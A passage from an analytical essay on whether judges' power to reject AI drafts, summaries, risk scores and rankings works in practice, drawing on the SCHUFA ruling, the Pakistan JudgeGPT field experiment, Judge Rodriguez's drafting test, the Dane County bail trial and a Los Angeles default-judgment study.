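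SCHUFA argued that the machine only advises and that a person with full power to ignore the advice makes the decision. The same reasoning underlies the premise that a judge who can refuse AI output is the one who decides. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In this case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

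The bank's power to lend to someone with a low score did not change the result. The court looked at how lenders behaved, and under that approach a power that people hardly ever use matters little. The applicant's complaint was about who had made the decision, and a score can determine that decision even if banks nearly always follow it for the good reason that it is accurate.

The direct effect on courts is small. The GDPR applies to courts, but ordinary data protection regulators cannot supervise them when they act judicially, and a separate directive covers the use of personal data in criminal cases. National law can also authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, one of the exceptions that Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists. The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts between businesses and customers, so a litigant who wanted to apply it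 to an AI draft would have to ask judges to extend it. In any case, a judge who has read the filings and thought about them is not making a solely automated decision. These European rules also do not bind courts in California or Wisconsin.

By analogy, though, the ruling weakens the case for relying on the formal power alone. Judge Clark is in the same position as the bank's loan officer. If every judge on a court worked as he does, the company that supplied the drafts would be deciding the court's cases in much the same sense that SCHUFA was deciding who got a loan.

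### Five conditions for a usable veto

The European guidance mentions authority, competence and relevant data, which are a good start on a list of what a judge needs for the power to refuse to be useful in practice. A simple way to test and extend the list is to imagine a judge who lacks one item but has everything else.

The first premise asserts that judges have authority, and they have it more completely than almost any other reviewer of AI output. Nobody can order a judge to sign. The attorneys who use Learned Hand's tool in Riverside don't have that independence. They can correct a research memo, but they cannot decide the motion.

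A judge with the authority to reject a bad draft also needs the competence to recognise one. Competence here means knowing the area of law and how the software tends to fail. Judge Rodriguez uses AI only for rulings in fields he knows well, so he can draw on his own legal knowledge when he checks the output. New York's training requirement addresses knowledge of the software.

The judge also needs information. Without it, even a competent judge who knows exactly what would make the draft wrong cannot find out whether it is. She needs the material that the software worked from, and sometimes a record of what the software did with it. Ho and Martin could tell how shallow their agent's searches were because they could inspect its steps. Horne, by contrast, could see Loomis's scores but not how COMPAS had reached them.

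Neither Article 14 nor the European guidance mentions time, although the AI Act elsewhere requires overseers to have the "necessary support", which might be read generously to include it. Suppose a judge has ten motions to decide in an eight-hour day and needs an hour to read the filings in each. She can read the filings in eight at most, which leaves no time to think or hear arguments. She can still legally refuse to sign the drafts for the other two, but she has no basis for refusing because she hasn't read the filings.

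The last condition is that refusal carries no penalty. Judges in most systems cannot lose their jobs for rejecting a draft, but there are milder penalties. A court could publicly rank its judges by how quickly they clear cases. It could require judges to explain in writing why they departed from a risk score, but not why they followed one. Outside pressure can have the same effect. If a judge overrides a high score and releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, news coverage will mention the score, and in California the judge may have to face the voters. A judge who detains someone because of a high score takes a much smaller risk, because nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

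No court could meet this condition literally, because whenever a judge rejects a draft, somebody has to write the ruling from scratch. A reasonable version is that the court adds no penalty of its own and leaves judges enough time for that extra work. The time and penalty conditions are hard to separate, because a judge who has time to read the draft but not to replace it will be reluctant to find fault with it.

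When all five conditions are met, a judge can use the veto but still might not. Clark had authority and, presumably, competence. The filings were available to him, nobody had rushed him, and he would have suffered nothing for refusing. He still didn't read the order. It is impossible to tell from statutes or court rules how often judges behave this way.

### Drafts, scores, summaries and rankings

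The five conditions are easier to meet for some AI outputs than for others. A full AI draft is in one respect the easiest to reject, even though it looks the most dangerous because it does the most work. Its reasoning is on the page, so a judge can look up each case it cites, compare each factual claim with the filings, and check whether the conclusion follows. If the draft misstates a deadline, the judge can find the error. The judge therefore has enough authority and information, but is more likely to lack time or the willingness to read the filings.

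A risk score is harder to reject intelligently. The judge has the authority to override it, but a score of eight out of ten contains no argument for her to find fault with. If she thinks the defendant is less dangerous than that, she can't tell from the score whether her estimate is the better one. She has a good reason to depart from it if she knows something it doesn't take into account, such as that the defendant has just moved away from the friends he used to offend with. Otherwise, she has to choose between her impression and a number whose basis she cannot inspect.

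A judge can check an AI summary as carefully as seems reasonable and still go wrong, because the summary may omit a fact that matters. Suppose the judge in the tenant's case reads a 40-sentence summary instead of the 600-page file. The summary gives the dates of the injury and the claim, the length of the deadline for suing and the landlord's argument, and every sentence links to the right page. But it leaves out the tenant's date of birth, which appears only once in the file, in a hospital record. The judge could then wrongly reject the claim as late, without knowing that the tenant was 16 when the injury happened and that this paused the deadline.

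A judge who follows all 40 links will find that all 40 sentences in the summary are true. She will then dismiss a claim that should have gone ahead, despite her power to reject the summary, because no sentence in it deserved rejection.

Engineers who build search tools distinguish precision, the share of what a system returns that is correct or relevant, from recall, the share of what it should return that it does. Links to sources let a judge check something like precision. The tenant lost because the summary's recall was poor, and the only sure way for a judge to check recall is to read the rest of the file, in which case the summary saves her very little time.

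Court rules tend to treat summaries as one of the safer uses of AI. The English pilots began with applications the judiciary considered lower-risk, including summaries and chronologies. English guidance suggests AI for summarising long texts but warns judges against using it for legal research, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is an invented case, but an invented case is much easier to catch than a fact missing from a summary.

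New York's policy states that summaries may be among AI's most valuable uses because they give the user the highlights of material that would take "an enormous amount of time" to read. Users must check a summary against the original if other court staff will rely on it or if the court will publish it. A judge who makes a summary for her own use has only the general duty to review AI content thoroughly. The judge in the tenant's case was careful, and she could say that she had met this duty.

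The EU's line between high-risk and ordinary tools raises the same problem. The Commission does not class tools that produce chronologies as high-risk because, it says, they organise the evidence without evaluating it or drawing conclusions. Yet any chronology shorter than the file involves choices about what matters. If the software left the tenant's date of birth out of a timeline instead of a summary, the claim would fail in the same way, but Article 14's oversight duties would not apply to the software.

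A good reply to this example is that courts don't depend on the judge alone to find the decisive fact. The tenant's lawyer would have put the client's age at the top of the brief. In California, if the judge issued a tentative ruling that ignored it, the lawyer would say so at the hearing, and the judge could still change her mind. When both sides have competent lawyers, this process probably catches most omissions that matter.

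The process works less well for a tenant without a lawyer, who may not know that being 16 mattered and so may never mention it. It also works less well when the judge reads only a summary of the briefs, because the software could omit both the fact and the argument based on it. The parties can't correct a summary that the court never shows them. When the process does work, the tenant's lawyer catches the error, and the veto lets the judge act on the correction. The veto alone would not have exposed the error.

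A ranking makes the problem worse because it can leave out whole cases. The UK's Ministry of Justice plans to test AI in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. The software will analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News. Suppose a court used such a tool to decide which of 300 waiting cases to hear first. One defendant is in custody and his case is ready, but the software has failed to register that the last forensic report has arrived, so it ranks his case 240th.

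The judge looks at the top 20 cases and confirms that every one is ready. To discover the mistake, she would have to open the files of cases that the ranking led her to leave for later. The defendant waits longer in prison and may have nothing to appeal against, because he has received no ruling and no reasons.

The AI Act's oversight duties may not cover such a tool. The Commission classifies software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays as administrative, but says this could change if the software also made legal assessments, such as whether the court has jurisdiction. Deciding that a case is ready for trial falls somewhere between assigning cases and making legal assessments.

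As with the missing fact, the person most likely to notice the mistake is outside the court. The defendant's lawyer could ask for an earlier date if she knew the case was ready and suspected something had gone wrong. The court could also have someone inspect a random selection of low-ranked cases, though that is a job for whoever runs the system. For reasons like this, some scholars would move the main responsibility for oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. The judge who approved the list could have moved number 240 to the top at any time, but nothing she saw gave her a reason to do so.

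## What time saved and staff feedback show

The case for AI in courts rests largely on saving time. Defenders of the judicial veto say that the software saves hours of drafting and routine work, so judges can still review each ruling as carefully as before. To test this, courts or researchers would have to record how long judges spent reading the file and checking the draft, with and without the software, and what they changed. They have mostly recorded things that are easier to measure, such as how many cases a court closed, how quickly a draft appeared, or whether staff liked the software.

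### The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan

The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where courts are very short of time. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a field experiment with JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers built with the country's judiciary. They randomly divided 1,559 judges from 118 trial courts, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan, into three groups.

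JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge typed a question, the software searched a library of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, then gave the model the ten passages that matched best. The answer cited those passages in footnotes, which the judge could open.

The largest group, 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. The course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments and an emphasis on checking the output against the sources. Another 180 judges got JudgeGPT but took only a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took the general course without access to JudgeGPT. The groups were uneven because many judges wanted both JudgeGPT and the course on using it, and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy asked the researchers to give both to more of them.

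Judges who took the JudgeGPT course logged in about 56 times each and sent about 212 prompts. Those who had the tool without the course logged in about 10 times and sent 25 prompts. Yet both groups reported almost identical support for using AI assistants in their work as judges. Support was about 0.22 points higher in each group than among the judges without access, who already averaged about 3.5 out of 4.

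Staff feedback can mislead a court that asks only whether its judges approve of AI, because judges who used JudgeGPT regularly and those who hardly used it gave the same answer. Approval also did not keep judges using the tool. It had 692 active users in March 2025 but only 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Some may have moved to newer chatbots.

The researchers also looked at whether courts closed more cases. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, so they compared districts. Districts where a larger share of judges had taken the JudgeGPT course closed more cases in 2024. In the median district, where about a fifth of the judges had taken it, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of what an average district closes.

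That is an impressive result, but it rests on fewer judges than the headline number suggests. The court figures end in 2024, and the two smaller groups did not start until February 2025, so the estimate depends on 487 judges who took the course in March and April 2024, and on a single year of results. Participation was also voluntary. What each volunteer received was randomly assigned, but the number of volunteers in each district was not, and a district with many keen judges might have sped up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues checked for this and found no significant link between a district's share of trained judges and its earlier caseload or size.

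The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. The researchers calculate that each trained judge closed about 38 more cases a month, on top of a usual 115. But trained judges each sent only a little over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, or roughly 22 a month, so each prompt would have had to produce nearly two extra closed cases. A judge could reuse one good template many times, and the course may have taught habits that helped without the chatbot. But the estimate could also reflect something unrelated to AI, since the number of cases closed nationally rose by half between 2023 and 2024, far more than JudgeGPT could explain. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, which cannot exceed 1, so either the table or the variable contains a mistake.

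The same estimate gives a saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues imagined a court where ten judges close a total of 1,150 cases a month. With JudgeGPT, eight judges could close slightly more than that. The court would save two salaries, worth about $24,600 a year, and pay $624 to run the software. If the software cost about three times as much per user, the saving would fall to $11.80 per dollar. No court actually cut any posts, and the calculation leaves out the wages of the people who built and maintained JudgeGPT, as well as the cost of wrong rulings.

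### Appeals and quality in Pakistan

There was no sign that appeals increased, though one might expect more of them if judges had started to sign bad drafts. On average, parties appealed in about 19 of every 1,000 closed cases, and the rate was slightly lower in districts with more trained judges. That difference was less than 1% of the average and was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The lack of an increase is still the best available evidence that a court can introduce AI on a large scale without an obvious collapse in quality.

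However, appeals are a slow and incomplete measure of error. A party has to suspect a mistake and have the money to challenge it. The researchers could count appeals but not how many succeeded, because Pakistan's higher courts may take years to decide whether the trial judge was wrong.

They also collected about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted through the courses, from before and after the experiment. An AI model, GPT-5-mini, chose the better of an earlier and a later judgment by the same judge. It preferred the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course, and 42% for judges without access. The difference was only weakly significant, and one of the paper's statistical tests was also consistent with no effect. GPT-5-mini might also favour prose polished by another OpenAI model. However, two Pakistani lawyers who repeated some of the comparisons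 agreed with GPT-5-mini about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

The lawyers and the model assessed clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning. They worked from the judgments themselves, which limited the errors they could find. A judgment that overlooked the tenant's age in the earlier example could still be clear, well organised and full of genuine citations.

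Most judges used JudgeGPT for fairly modest tasks. In more than half of their conversations, they asked it to explain a point of law or procedure. In about 18%, they gave it work more central to judging, such as the reasoning or the outcome, with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Judges who had taken the course were more likely to ask for edits and summaries, and less likely to ask the open-ended legal questions on which chatbots more often make things up.

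It would be very useful to know whether the judge with the two brothers ignored JudgeGPT's answer, checked it, or copied it into a ruling. But the researchers classified the judges' prompts without looking at JudgeGPT's replies, and they report no count of the answers that judges edited, rejected or wrongly accepted. A court can therefore learn from the experiment that its output may rise and its appeals may not, but not whether the judges' review had anything to do with this.

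The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* suggests that the gains are a minimum, because newer models write better and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4. That seems likely for speed, but better writing also makes it more tempting to ask for the whole ruling. Most Pakistani judges avoided that use, which depends most on a judge's review.

### Judge Rodriguez's ten months

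Judge Rodriguez tried a comparison on one of his own cases, a trial about a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He and his staff wrote the ruling in the ordinary way and published it before he asked an AI tool to draft findings from the same evidence.

Rodriguez has said that AI took minutes to produce a first draft that had taken his team weeks, although it needed some fact-checking, according to eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), he said that a ruling that took ten months could have gone out in two. The two months is his untested estimate of how long it would take to get a draft and make sure it was right.

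Rodriguez had planned to publish how well and how quickly the AI performed, according to a Bloomberg Law report reposted in beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*. His own account, *Judging AI* (2025), gives much more detail on how well the AI did than on time. He asked his clerks and interns to track the hours they spent summarising testimony, but he gives no total. He says only that they were much slower than the usual rate of about 25 pages an hour, which he attributes to their wish to be exact.

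Rodriguez prints two summaries of how kerbside voting works, one by an intern and one by the AI tool. The AI's summary took seconds and drew on several witnesses, whereas the intern's covered one witness on one day. Rodriguez thought the intern's version would have been more useful in a ruling. He used the AI's version to find the relevant evidence, clicking through to the transcript when the summary seemed shallow. The software did the searching, and he read more of the record as a result. This is probably the best example of time saved entirely on routine work.

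The drafting test went less smoothly. Rodriguez first asked for findings and legal conclusions on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing near postal ballots violated free speech. He got 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and included parties he had already dismissed from the case. The draft applied strict scrutiny, the same legal standard as his own ruling, but he suspected that it matched the plaintiffs' position only because they had filed more briefs than the defendants. A judge who checked only the legal standard would have found nothing wrong, yet the same software might fail in a case where the losing side filed more.

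Rodriguez's second prompt worked much better, producing ten pages with specific and accurate examples of groups that had cut back their work with voters. But by his own account, he had put "some judgments and assumptions about the facts and claims" into that prompt. He named the parties that mattered, told the model to look for witnesses who had found the law confusing, and asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the groups' speech. He could write those instructions because he had spent months on the case.

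The experiment therefore gives good support to Rodriguez's current habit of deciding first and using AI to write up the result, but much less to starting from the AI's draft. It also doesn't show that ten months of work could shrink to two, because some of the ten months went into learning what to ask for, and a new judge on the case would still need that time.

The same problem affects smaller savings. Rodriguez told Wu that his clerks would be "wasting" their time if they still wrote chronologies themselves. Much of the typing probably is a waste, but a clerk who builds a chronology by hand has to go through the file, and might come across a hospital record with the tenant's date of birth. Drafting and checking are partly the same activity, so a court that stops clerks from drafting may unintentionally lose some of the checking.

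Rodriguez described the errors he found, which is more than most evaluations do. But he was unusually well prepared to find them, because he had already written the correct answer. He didn't test how many of the first draft's faults a judge new to the case would notice. His test also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed.

### What early adopters say

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American body that studies and advises courts, interviewed 13 state and federal judges for an hour each in October and November 2025. *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises the interviews. The judges came from ten states and served on courts ranging from trial courts to courts of last resort. The interviewers chose them as early adopters, and all of them used generative AI. They named greater efficiency as its main benefit, and all agreed that judges must remain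 "the deciders".

Those are the answers one would expect from people who had chosen to use the technology. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the judges used AI mainly for work with little bearing on cases, such as speeches, staff training and planning legal education events. They could save plenty of time on such work without weakening their review of anything. Some also used it to summarise filings or draft opinions, though they drafted opinions with it only after deciding the case themselves.

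For legal research, however, many of the judges said that an AI tool had referred them to a case that did not exist or had described a real one wrongly. They therefore had to check everything, and several had stopped using AI for research because the checking used up the time they had saved.

These judges reviewed properly and saved no time, which weakens the claim that judges can save time without reviewing less. Legal research is also the most common use of AI among the federal judges whom Jaitley and colleagues surveyed. Some of those judges may have better tools or ask easier questions. Several judges in the NCSC interviews said they only "delegate" questions when they already know roughly the answer, which makes checking much faster. But if one judge saves an hour on research and another saves nothing, the reason may simply be that only the second looked up the cases.

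Interviews with thirteen judges who volunteered can't show how common any of this is, and the interviewers did not watch them work or count their corrections. The Thomson Reuters Institute took part in the project, and its parent company owns many of the AI tools that American judges use, as PYMNTS has noted. Even so, the judges' unflattering comments about legal research suggest that they spoke freely.

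Other widely quoted figures measure only expectations. Warren (2025) reported that 55% of respondents in a survey of American courts expected AI to have a transformative or high impact on their work. In June 2026, ministers announced a Crown Court trial in England that they believe could save "thousands of hours" of preparation, according to Scottish Legal News, but the trial had not yet produced any results. They describe the tools as digital paralegals that will summarise documents but play no part in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers in criminal cases, replied that "the devil is always in the details". Summaries save time by leaving out details, which is also the source of his concern.

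### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how a court's time savings could look better and better while its review gets worse.

Suppose a court's judges write 1,000 orders by hand and spend 60 minutes on each. Fifty contain a material error, meaning one serious enough to change the result. The court then buys software that drafts all 1,000 orders, and 100 of the drafts contain a material error. How many of those errors reach the parties depends on how carefully the judges review the drafts.

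| How the judges work | Hours spent | Hours saved | Errors caught | Orders issued with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write by hand, 60 minutes each | 1,000 | 0 | – | 50 |
| Review AI drafts for 30 minutes, catching 80% of errors | 500 | 500 | 80 | 20 |
| Review AI drafts for 10 minutes, catching 40% of errors | 167 | 833 | 40 | 60 |
| Sign AI drafts unread | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

When judges review the drafts carefully, the court saves half its time and issues fewer than half as many wrong orders, even though the drafts are worse than the judges' own work. Defenders of the veto have this outcome in mind, and it is plausible.

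With hurried review, the court issues more wrong orders than it did by hand, but its annual report would show 833 hours saved instead of 500. If time were the only measure, the judges who signed everything unread would rank highest.

Time spent correcting errors widens the gap between careful and hurried judges further. Suppose a judge who finds a material error has to spend an hour writing the order from scratch. The careful judges find 80 errors, so their saving falls from 500 hours to 420. The hurried judges find only 40 and still save 793 hours. An error reduces the court's time savings only if a judge catches it or somebody later appeals.

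Staff feedback might not reveal the problem. The hurried judges have more free time than the careful ones and have found half as many mistakes, so they could sincerely report that the software is faster and more reliable.

A court could separately measure *E*, the number of drafts with a material error, and *c*, the share of those errors that judges catch. The number of wrong orders issued is *E* × (1 − *c*). To issue no more than the 50 wrong orders that judges wrote by hand, the careful reviewers could receive up to 250 faulty drafts in 1,000, but the hurried reviewers only 83.

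Now suppose the court buys much better software, and only 20 of its 1,000 drafts contain a material error. The judges know how good it is, so they spend ten minutes on each draft and catch just 20% of the errors. They issue 16 wrong orders, far fewer than the 50 they used to produce by hand and slightly fewer than with careful review of the weaker software.

The people who come before this court are better off, and it would be unreasonable to insist on handwritten orders for the 34 who now get a correct one. But the judges' veto prevents very few errors. If the judges had signed every draft unread, 20 wrong orders would have gone out instead of 16. They spent 167 hours to prevent four errors, or about 42 hours for each, and a court administrator might well ask whether the review is worth the time.

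One answer is that the software may not stay that good. Suppose an update or a new type of case raises the number of faulty drafts back to 100. The judges catch 20% of the errors, as before, so 80 wrong orders go out. The court still saves 833 hours, and its judges have no reason to change their opinion of the software. The court's accuracy depended on the supplier's product, so it fell when the product got worse. A court with careful judges would have issued 20 wrong orders in the same situation.

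A court could therefore have either accuracy or oversight without the other. Pakistan's steady appeal rate is equally consistent with judges catching the software's mistakes and with the software making few mistakes that mattered. Riverside asks whether the tool helps staff, and they could answer with an enthusiastic yes in every row of the table except the first.

### Where the saved time goes

Even when the time saved comes from routine work, a court has to decide how to use it. Judge Albright hopes judges will use it for the issues the parties contest, and the benefits reported in the NCSC interviews include "more time and mental space" for other parts of the job. But an hour used for an additional case is no longer available for a difficult one, and courts with long queues have strong reasons to use the time for additional cases.

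Judges in Pakistan seem to have used the time they saved to close more cases. Those with JudgeGPT reported spending about as long on legal research and writing as the other judges, roughly 16 hours a week, and rated their workload about the same. Mehmood and colleagues see this as good news because it suggests that judges closed more cases without working longer. But if trained judges really closed a third more cases in the same hours, the average time per case fell by about a quarter. The study can't show how much of that reduction came from less typing and how much from less reading. The difference could matter a great deal to some defendants, because the increase in closed cases was larger for criminal cases than for civil ones.

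A court can reasonably use the time saved to decide more cases. Waiting years for a ruling about one's land or children is also an injustice, and a quicker decision with slightly less thought behind it may serve people better. Rodriguez makes the same point about Texas, where he wants parties to get answers sooner. But a court that uses the saved time for extra cases can't also claim that it gives hard cases more attention. The $38.50 figure counts the benefit as salaries the court would no longer need to pay. If the court cut those jobs, each of the eight remaining judges would have to close about 153 cases a month instead of 115.

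Some of the time AI saves courts may go to reading more material, because AI also helps everyone else write faster. The judges NCSC interviewed worried about a surge of filings from people who use AI to sue without a lawyer, and one already described the increase as "dramatic". Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that the amount of data reaching judges keeps growing.

In the invented court, results with the first, weaker software depend heavily on this choice. The judges have 1,000 hours, which used to be enough to write 1,000 orders by hand. If they review each draft for 30 minutes and use all the saved time for more cases, they can issue 2,000 orders, of which 40 will be wrong. They would then serve twice as many people with fewer total errors than before. If the queue is longer and the court presses them to spend ten minutes on each draft, they can issue 6,000 orders, of which 360 will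 be wrong. The error rate would rise to 6%, from 5% when the judges wrote every order themselves, and they would have no more time for a difficult case than they had then.

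## Whether judges catch the errors

Defenders of the judicial veto assume that judges who review AI output catch the errors that matter. Researchers have tested a similar assumption on real judges, but with risk scores rather than AI-written text. The best test so far with AI-written text used law students.

### The Dane County trial

A risk score can predict crime well without improving judges' decisions, because they may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on what happens when judges receive risk scores. The most rigorous study they found took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature, with no deposit.

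*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of these decisions. In a random half of the cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses the defendant's age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but the figure in the trial's own table is 75.5%. Judges who had not seen the recommendation still made the same choice as the formula in 69.9% of cases. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

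It is hard to tell whether the changed decisions were improvements. Judges decide well when they release people who would behave and demand bail from people who would not, but nobody can observe how someone who stayed in jail would have behaved outside. The random assignment, however, makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so each should contain the same share of people who would behave if released. If judges released more of those people in one group, they must have demanded bail from fewer of them there. The researchers could therefore compare the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

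The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who had the recommendation and judges who didn't. A court that always followed the formula would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model tested in the judge's place also did worse.

The power to refuse the formula's recommendations therefore helped defendants in Dane County, because the formula was harsher and less accurate than the judges. But the court would have done just as well without the formula. Among cases in which the formula recommended bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make judges any better at identifying people they could safely release.

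These are interim data, and the findings have already changed once. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found tentative evidence that the formula led to gentler decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant effect on accuracy for either sex. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that a second randomised trial, in Polk County, Iowa, did change what judges decided. Judges there became more lenient in some decisions and harsher in others, but reoffending stayed the same and missed court dates may have increased.

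### How often judges override a score, and how well

Judges elsewhere also often override risk scores. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges frequently departed from the score, and were more lenient than it implied towards young defendants and harsher towards Black defendants. The overall rate of imprisonment did not fall.

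Some of these overrides are easy to defend. Young people reoffend more often, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves another chance, and a sentence has purposes besides preventing crime. The same discretion also led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which are much harder to defend.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured the quality of overrides more directly, in the bail decisions of 62 judges. Some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release a defendant when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it means a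 court can't tell from its override rate whether its judges are overriding the algorithm because of relevant knowledge or prejudice.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show over-reliance, meaning that judges do not seem to accept wrong risk scores that they would have corrected unaided. In Virginia, the score's influence on judges shrank over time, whereas it would be expected to grow if they were gradually deferring to it more. The best available evidence contradicts critics who treat rubber-stamping as inevitable, at least for risk scores. But it covers only a few tools, nearly all of them American, and most are simple formulas that predate modern AI.

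A judge who often overrides a formula isn't rubber-stamping it, but her overrides can still add more errors than they correct. Suppose a formula gives the wrong recommendation in 100 of 1,000 bail cases, and a judge departs from it in 30% of cases at random. She corrects 30 of the wrong recommendations but also reverses 270 of the 900 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 340.

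More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the judge corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the judge makes wrong. The veto reduces errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Overrides based on a hunch do more harm when the tool is more accurate. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a judge who corrects 80% of its errors still improves overall accuracy as long as she changes fewer than about 9% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.8%.

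### Default judgments in Los Angeles

For text, the best evidence comes from the Los Angeles court that is testing Learned Hand's software, though that evidence concerns a different tool. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the court can give the company a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so the court's staff usually have to find flaws in the claim themselves.

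Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first measured how well human review works without AI. They audited 188 cases in which the court had given default judgments to companies that buy old debts. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as the company having sued too late, should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, an inconsistency should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

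The court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests to its staff each year. The researchers estimate from the weekly caseload and available hours that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. A file is about 55 pages long, and the attorneys have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. About half of the audited cases were randomly selected requests. The court had granted all of these, including six that it should have rejected outright.

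The attorneys who reviewed these files knew the law and weren't deferring to a machine, but nobody can read 55 pages in four minutes. A court that allowed the same time for checking an AI draft against the file would have little reason to expect better results. The audit also sets a realistic standard for judging the software, which is the work of a hurried attorney rather than an ideal one.

### The experiment with 66 law students

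Worledge and colleagues then built what they call a Default Assistant, using the language model GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, copies out quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the evidence.

The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a session designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers chose at random who had the assistant.

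Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. Changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or sex made almost no difference to the assistant's accuracy.

This is good evidence that people and software together can do better than people alone, but weaker evidence that the veto helps, because the assistant did nearly as well without the students.

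| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
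| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students improved the assistant's results by one to three percentage points on six of the requirements and made them worse on the remaining one. Their overall advantage over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But in a few cases, students with the assistant accepted wrong recommendations where students without it had judged correctly. This over-reliance occurred across the requirements, and they think it would be hard to eliminate.

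If the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but were only slightly more accurate than it was, they must also have rejected good advice. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant would get about 73 answers in 1,000 wrong, and the students who used it about 63. If they corrected more than half of the 73, at most 36 of those errors survived. At least 27 or so of the students' 63 errors must then be correct answers that they changed to wrong ones. Their overrides did slightly more good than harm, with a net reduction of about 10 errors per 1,000 answers.

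Students with the assistant were only slightly better at catching defects that should have ended the case. Of each group's 204 case reviews, 11 involved such a defect, and students rejected nine of these with the assistant and eight without it. They improved much more on claims for too much money, catching 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it. For wrong or unsupported addresses, they caught 12 of 19 with it and 13 without it. These numbers are too small to prove much, but most of the overall gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer sound claims. That is fair to creditors and saves the court time, but it doesn't help a defendant who never owed the money.

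The researchers acknowledge several limits. The students were new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The students also had up to ten minutes per case instead of four, and a checklist the court does not normally use. Even the students without the assistant rejected more bad claims than the court had. The researchers also warn that over-reliance could grow over weeks or months, which a single four-hour session could not reveal. They are planning a year-long study with the court.

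Nobody in the experiment was a judge. In the real process, a staff attorney would use the assistant and a judge would then rely on the attorney, so an error would have to get past both of them, though the judge might not look for it.

### From scores to fluent drafts

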